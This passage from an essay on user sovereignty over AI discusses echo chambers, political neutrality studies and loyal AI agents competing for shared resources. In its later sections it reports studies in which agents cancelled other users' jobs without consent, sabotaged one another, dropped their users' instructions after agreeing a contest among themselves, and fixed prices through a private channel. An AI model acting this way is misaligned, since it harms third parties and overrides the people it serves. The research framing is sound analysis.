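The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein focuses on democracy, though he is often grouped with these critics. In *Republic.com* (2001), he worried about a future in which everyone reads a "Daily Me", a newspaper filtered to their own taste. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he granted that the internet lets people learn far more than before, and faster, but he was concerned about the effect on self-government when people use it to avoid whatever they haven't chosen.

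Sunstein distinguished consumer sovereignty from political sovereignty. Consumer sovereignty means that people get what they want at the price, with their tastes taken as given. Political sovereignty means that citizens govern themselves by giving one another reasons, and their tastes may change as they do so. Sunstein thought political sovereignty requires people to come across subjects and opinions they didn't select, and to share some experiences with other citizens. Metapsychology's review of the second edition, *Republic.com 2.0*, describes the view he opposed, that reading only partisan news has no more bearing on freedom than buying pink sneakers instead of blue ones.

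A reader can reject Taylor's claim that some goods are irreducibly shared, and everything Sandel and other communitarians say about the self, and still think that voters need to have met the other side's case. Sunstein feared some kinds of community, namely close groups of like-minded people who talk mostly to one another and grow more extreme. If a chatbot helped a religious minority preserve its language and customs, a communitarian might be delighted, but Sunstein would want to know whether the members still heard from anyone else. In *Democratic Time*, a reply to Sunstein, the press critic Jay Rosen describes communities of interest as competing with "the larger polity".

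Hutt considered consumers' sovereignty and electors' sovereignty complementary. Sunstein sees more of a conflict between them, and Rosen agrees, because time spent on private choices can't be spent on public ones. Rosen wants to protect both by letting the public sphere compete in the marketplace and also *with* it when a society sets its priorities.

A chatbot seems bad for both of Sunstein's conditions. The user picks the subject, so they rarely come across news they weren't looking for, such as a strike or a famine, and the answer they get may be unlike anyone else's. But a chatbot can also explain an opponent's argument patiently and at any length, which few newspapers do. Sunstein's argument implies that good private choices could still leave citizens badly prepared to govern, and that they may act together to correct this. It doesn't require anyone to take the settings away from users.

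### Salem and the single chatbot

Liberals have long replied to communitarians that communities can be oppressive. The political theorist Amy Gutmann wrote in 1985 that communitarian critics want us to live in Salem but not to believe in witches. Communities with a strong sense of their common good have often felt entitled to punish people who don't fit. For a woman who has begun to doubt the teachings of her strict religious community, a private chatbot may be the only adviser she can safely consult. She would lose that adviser if the chatbot reflected her community's views. The danger is greater when a state defines the community. Timoneda notes that Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

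Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), replied to Sandel that liberals need only hold that no particular attachment is beyond question, and don't need to imagine a self without attachments. The daughter can treat her duty to her father as fixed this year and come to question it later. This seems right, and it makes the settings page less objectionable, since a user can write down a commitment without treating it as a mere preference.

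Kymlicka's reply is less effective against Taylor, because a shared language can decay while every speaker remains free to question everything. The example of Salem shows that nobody should have unlimited power to enforce common goods. Most communitarians would accept that, and it does not imply that common goods are worthless.

Liberals can add that one uniform AI would also narrow public life. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which argues for more plural chatbots, warns that a chatbot with a single persona can produce "manufactured consensus". If a slightly left-leaning default became the nation's common ground, conservatives could fairly complain that they didn't share it. Mill similarly complained that public opinion pressed people into a few moulds.

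But people can share terms and facts without sharing conclusions, and the argument about common ground requires only shared terms and facts. A default answer that sets out the main positions on gun control in words each side would accept gives everyone a shared starting point for debate without having to tell them what to think.

### Whether people want an echo

If users strongly preferred an AI that agreed with them, freedom of choice would produce the outcome Sunstein feared. Two large studies suggest this preference is fairly weak.

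Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 judgments of AI answers on 30 political topics and found that most models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality than slanted ones. Partisans were more forgiving of answers that leaned their own way, but they still preferred neutral ones. The researchers hadn't yet tested personalized answers or leading questions, and people may be more public-spirited when judging answers for a survey than they are at home. In other research, people preferred chatbots that shared their views.

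Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, looked more closely at what balance costs. They define a neutral answer by how two opposing groups receive it. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the approval an answer gets from each side. First discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap:

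gap = |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose the two sides' approval of three answers about police funding is 80% and 35% for the first, 66% and 62% for the second, and 50% and 50% for the third. The third is eliminated because both sides approve of the second more. Of the remaining two, the second counts as neutral because its gap is 4 points, compared with 45 for the first. Without the elimination step, an evasive answer that annoyed everyone equally would count as ideal.

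The researchers then had 7,434 Americans rate 1,600 answers to questions on 20 issues, adapted from Reddit posts. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%. Participants' approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers written entirely from their own side.

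So people like agreement a little better, which may help explain why studies of their preferences reach different conclusions. A loss of under 10% probably wouldn't make many users switch chatbots, but training on users' ratings can pick up a small but consistent preference.

Stray and colleagues think neutrality matters because it maintains trust, and they would rather have one source that everybody trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. They don't claim that every AI should be neutral. Their definition suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts, and they chose their 20 issues accordingly. On a factual question such as whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, the answer that opposing groups approve of most equally might be the hedged one that ChatGPT gave to right-wing populists.

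### A chatbot that disagrees with its own side

AI might even repair some common ground. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk briefly with a chatbot about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. The researchers expected the chatbot to help most when it broke the usual link between party and opinion.

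The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. People who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them ended with a smaller gap in warmth towards the two parties than the comparison group, by 5.3 points or about 11% of the starting gap. They also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer on the issue, or about 19%. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them had smaller effects, 3.1 points on warmth and 4.6 on perceived distance. Participants' own opinions on the issue hardly changed.

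The agreeable opponent made people warmer towards the other party, while the dissenting ally mainly made them cooler towards their own. Someone who cares about community could call the second result a loss, since it narrowed the divide by weakening people's attachment to their own party. Part of the measured benefit may also reflect the comparison chatbot's effect, because an ally that agrees with everything could harden people's feelings.

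At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered the questions again, and nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared. The exception was that people who had met the dissenting ally still saw more distance between themselves and their own party. Participants had only one short conversation, so this doesn't show that regular contact would fail.

Participants found conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, even though the quality of discussion was as good or better. A user choosing an assistant for enjoyment would therefore tend to avoid one that challenged them, although that kind did the most for public life. This is the conflict Sunstein describes between the consumer and the citizen. A user might still choose as a citizen by asking for an assistant that argues back.

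### From answers to norms

The audits show that the same chatbot can give different people different political answers, but they examined only what chatbots wrote and did not follow readers. Kim and colleagues followed people for about a month, but measured their feelings about parties, not whether they still shared facts or a vocabulary. Neither kind of study can show or rule out lasting damage to public norms.

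An experiment that could do so would have to run for a year or more and assign tailored or common answers to whole towns or campuses rather than to individuals. If Taylor is right, the good at risk belongs to the group, and a few people with tailored assistants would still benefit from a common language that everyone else maintained. Researchers would then need to bring the residents together. They could test whether people who disagree about a local tax can state each other's case, or whether the losing side accepts a vote.

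Until someone runs that experiment, it would be hard to justify stopping adults from asking for partisan answers. Limits on tailoring that users never requested are much easier to justify, because they take no choice away from users. According to Fortune (2025), Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election, thinks a chatbot should start with "a fairly generic answer" to a political question and let the conversation shape what follows. Everyone would then begin from roughly the same place, and users who wanted a conservative or socialist account could ask for one and would know they were getting it.

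## Agents that each serve one user in shared settings

The AIs in the earlier cases mostly wrote text or made pictures. An AI agent can also act for its user, often with little supervision, such as by booking a doctor's appointment, bidding for a flat or haggling over a second-hand sofa. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe such agents as market participants that act for "principals", meaning the people or organisations they serve.

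Your chatbot can give you the answer you want without stopping mine from giving me the one I want, but if your agent books a clinic's last appointment on Monday, my agent can't book it. User sovereignty assumes that private choices, added together, leave the life people share intact. Agents can test that assumption even when they do something as ordinary as booking an appointment.

### The case for loyal agents

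Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that agents should represent their users and nobody else. They expect that, by default, the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce will control the agents too. Such "platform agents" could watch their users closely and steer them towards the companies' products. Switching would also be hard, because a new agent would lack the old one's years of knowledge about the user.

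An "agent advocate" would instead represent its user like a lawyer, with no competing obligations. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. If a buyer and a seller each had one, neither would depend on an intermediary with its own interests, which is close to Pettit's idea of non-domination. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues want broad public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from blocking advocates.

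Loyalty matters more when an AI acts than when it only gives advice, since a user can ignore bad advice but may be stuck with a bad purchase. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that someone who gives an agent their bank details doesn't want it to donate their money to charity, or to accept a poor deal because the other side asked politely.

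Kapoor and colleagues concede that loyal agents don't address collective action problems, in which everyone ends up worse off because each person pursues their own interests. But they think these agents wouldn't necessarily make such problems worse.

### Ten patients and their backup bookings

Suppose ten patients use the same clinic, and each has a loyal agent. If every agent makes one booking, everybody waits 10 days. An agent can also hold a second booking as a backup. This gets its own patient seen 3 days sooner on average, but it ties up a slot and so adds 1 day to the wait of all ten patients, including its own. If *b* is the total number of backups, the waits in days are:

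without a backup: 10 + b

with a backup: 10 + b − 3

| Backups held | Wait for patients with one | Wait for patients without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 days |
| 1 | 8 days | 11 days |
| 9 | 16 days | 19 days |
| 10 | 17 days | – |

An agent that holds a backup appointment gets its own patient seen 2 days sooner, whatever the other agents do, so a loyal agent will always hold one. When all ten agents hold backups, every patient waits 17 days instead of 10.

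None of the patients chose badly. They all wanted to see a doctor soon, and every agent did the best it could for its patient. The result would be the same if the patients had thought carefully about their settings, understood them fully and had a hundred agents to choose from. One patient can't fix it alone. If Maria tells her agent to give up its backup, she waits 19 days instead of 17, and the other nine each wait one day less.

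The problem would disappear if all ten patients told their agents to care about every patient equally, because a backup saves one patient 3 days but sets the group back 10. But this works only if nearly all of them do it, and user sovereignty leaves each of them free to refuse.

Agents may well make such problems worse, despite what Kapoor and colleagues hope. Many people wouldn't bother to hold a backup booking, which protects everyone else, but tedium doesn't deter software. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that shared a job queue set up programs that checked it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117.

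At the clinic, every patient causes a little of the delay and suffers from all of it, whereas a man who requests a fake nude of a colleague wrongs one identifiable woman, and an AI can refuse him. We could call each backup booking a small harm to the other nine patients, but an ordinary booking also takes a slot that somebody else might have wanted, and Mill's principle can't forbid ordinary bookings. An AI that checked each request for harm would therefore find none to refuse.

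### Four simulated settings

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single "coordinator" that served every user with teams of agents that each served one user. The study used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios across four settings. All the users were simulated, and no scenario had enough of the shared resource to satisfy everyone independently. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, with teams whose agents could message one another.

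| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| 4 programmers need their code merged before a deadline | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
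| 4 to 16 people order a meal or book a trip together | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse with the computing budget, at 7% and 2%, and rarely honoured the special request. In the clinic, however, they did as well as teams that could, or better, for four of the five models, probably because all the agents could read the same patient notes.

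Much of the gap came from agents serving their users badly rather than too loyally. In the computing-budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, another agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before the message arrived.

Some agents put their own user first at others' expense. When agents shared a computing budget, the OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, because the score counted the total value of finished work. A group can therefore score well even when a user loses a job without being asked, and a coordinator can also score well by dropping somebody's work.

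The gap was also avoidable. At the clinic, stricter shared instructions raised the teams to 95% and 92%, above the coordinators, though the coordinators hadn't received those instructions. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader ranking jobs by value. Both changes worked by giving the agents a common policy that no single user had set.

### From simulations to real markets

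The clinic example assumes agents serve their users perfectly, but in many simulations they don't. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a GPT model repeatedly chose between two roads. When a daily tip about the emptier road came with a warning that others might follow the tip, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved its user over an hour by switching while the others stayed, so a more capable loyal agent would have switched.

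In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found something similar when four agents shared an energy reserve that refilled itself. The agents were told to protect their own electricity supply. They overdrew the reserve when energy was scarce and had less later. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to the future.

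Greater skill won't solve a true dilemma like the one at the clinic. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four classic games in which everybody gains if everybody cooperates but each player does better by not cooperating. When the games were played once, the newer models almost always refused to cooperate. The researchers had told them to maximise their own points, which largely explains the result, but a loyal agent has much the same instruction.

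Unlike these simulations, real markets have prices, deposits and people who complain, all of which could help. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that overload almost vanished when resources were plentiful. Real agents also won't all be copies with the same instructions. In the experimental market in *Agentic Interactions*, where people wrote the instructions for their own buying and selling agents, results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person.

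The simulations are therefore good evidence that today's agents can fail together even when each has a reasonable task, but weak evidence about how often this will happen in real markets or how much it will cost. *Worse Together* also cannot show whether a coordinator would beat a market, because the teams had no prices and the coordinator had no owner with interests of its own.

### Rules that every agent must follow

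The clinic could allow one booking per patient. Everybody would then wait 10 days, and even a completely selfish patient should vote for the rule. Each patient loses authority over one decision, whether to hold a backup booking, and keeps the rest. That authority goes to whoever writes and enforces the rule, such as the clinic or a legislature.

A rule needs enforcement because every agent still gains by breaking it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin popularized the idea that unregulated commons end in ruin, but Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues showed that communities can sustain shared resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions among the conditions for doing so. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that identify each agent and trace it to someone accountable, along with clearinghouses that check transactions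 between agents. A clearinghouse would gain some power, but they argue it wouldn't become a new platform because it would do only one job.

A ban on backups can be too blunt, because a patient whose illness flares up without warning may need one. The clinic could instead charge for backups, which would leave the choice with patients but favour richer ones.

Some rules take almost no authority away from users. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings and blocked agents from checking out before reading all pending messages, 73% of Opus 5's runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the bookings were rerun without the block. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that agents from two of the models tested spread themselves better across two servers when each received a different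 number, with no instructions about how to use it. These rules only prevent users from having their agent ignore its messages or use the same number as another user's agent, and no user would miss either option.

### Agreements between agents

The ten agents could also negotiate a deal to hold no backups. This seems to suit user sovereignty best because nobody imposes the deal, but each patient gives up the freedom to change their mind while it lasts. Authority passes to the agents that set the terms and to whoever enforces them.

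Without enforcement, each agent can still get its patient seen 2 days sooner by breaking its promise. Wyse and colleagues note that an AI agent's promise may be worth especially little, because agents that people can create and shut down at will have difficulty building a lasting reputation. In their experiments, pairs of agents needed each other's chips to cross a board of coloured squares. Contracts enforced by code or by an AI judge could produce better results than ordinary trading did.

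Tewolde and colleagues found that enforceable contracts raised average cooperation from 7% to 80%, on a scale where 0% means nobody cooperates and 100% means everybody does. Letting players see one another's past behaviour raised it only to between 23% and 32%. These games had two or three players, though, and deals are harder in large groups. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this point about bargaining between firms that automate jobs, where each firm gains by breaking the deal and the others can't observe its choice.

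The clinic has the same problem. If four patients agree to hold no backups and the other six refuse, the four each wait 16 days, a little better than 17. But the six each wait only 13 days, so each of the four would rather be outside the deal.

Agents may also concede things their users wouldn't have. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. They often sabotaged one another, but in several runs they agreed to hold a speed contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Users might prefer that to hours of sabotage, but the agents conceded without asking them.

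A deal can benefit everyone who signs it and still hurt others. When Anthropic had competing sellers' agents maximise profit and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny on a public listings board. Each agent served its seller loyally, at the buyers' expense. Hutt wanted a strong state to break up cartels, and agreements between agents will probably need the same supervision.

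### One agent for everybody

A single coordinator could hold no backups and give the earliest appointments to the sickest patients. It also takes the most authority from users, who can tell it what they want but no longer decide what their agent does when their wishes conflict with someone else's.

That authority goes to whoever sets the coordinator's priorities. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the permitted action *a* that maximises a weighted sum:

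w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Here *Uᵢ* is how good the action is for user *i*, and *wᵢ* is how much that user counts. The weights have to come from outside the formula. Suppose Monday's last appointment is worth 6 to one patient and 4 to another. With equal weights, the first patient gets it. If the second pays for a premium account with a weight of 2, their claim counts as 8 and they get it. Today's models also don't reliably follow the priorities they are given. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to apply the right order of priority when users' instructions conflicted, and leaked more private information as conversations went on.

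Defenders of loyal agents can reply that this is still a platform agent. A company that ran everyone's coordinator could add its own profit to the sum, and patients would struggle to notice because each sees only their own appointment. The company could also change the weights as easily as OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and a patient who left might have no other way to reach the clinic.

This is a strong argument against having a single coordinator for shopping, travel and work. It is much weaker against a coordinator that only assigns appointments at one clinic, since receptionists have always done that.

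Users can also keep the option to leave. Tewolde and colleagues tested "mediators", which act only for players who choose to delegate to them and publish their whole plan in advance. A mediator for the clinic could promise to hold no backups if all ten patients join, and otherwise to hold one for each patient who joined. A patient who left would then wait at least 17 days instead of 10, so nobody would gain by leaving. In their tests, mediators raised cooperation to about 70% on the researchers' scale.

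Such a scheme is the form of coordinator closest to user sovereignty, because patients know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. But if one patient refuses, or one agent misreads the offer, everyone waits at least 16 days, so a clinic with thousands of patients would probably do better to limit each patient to one booking.
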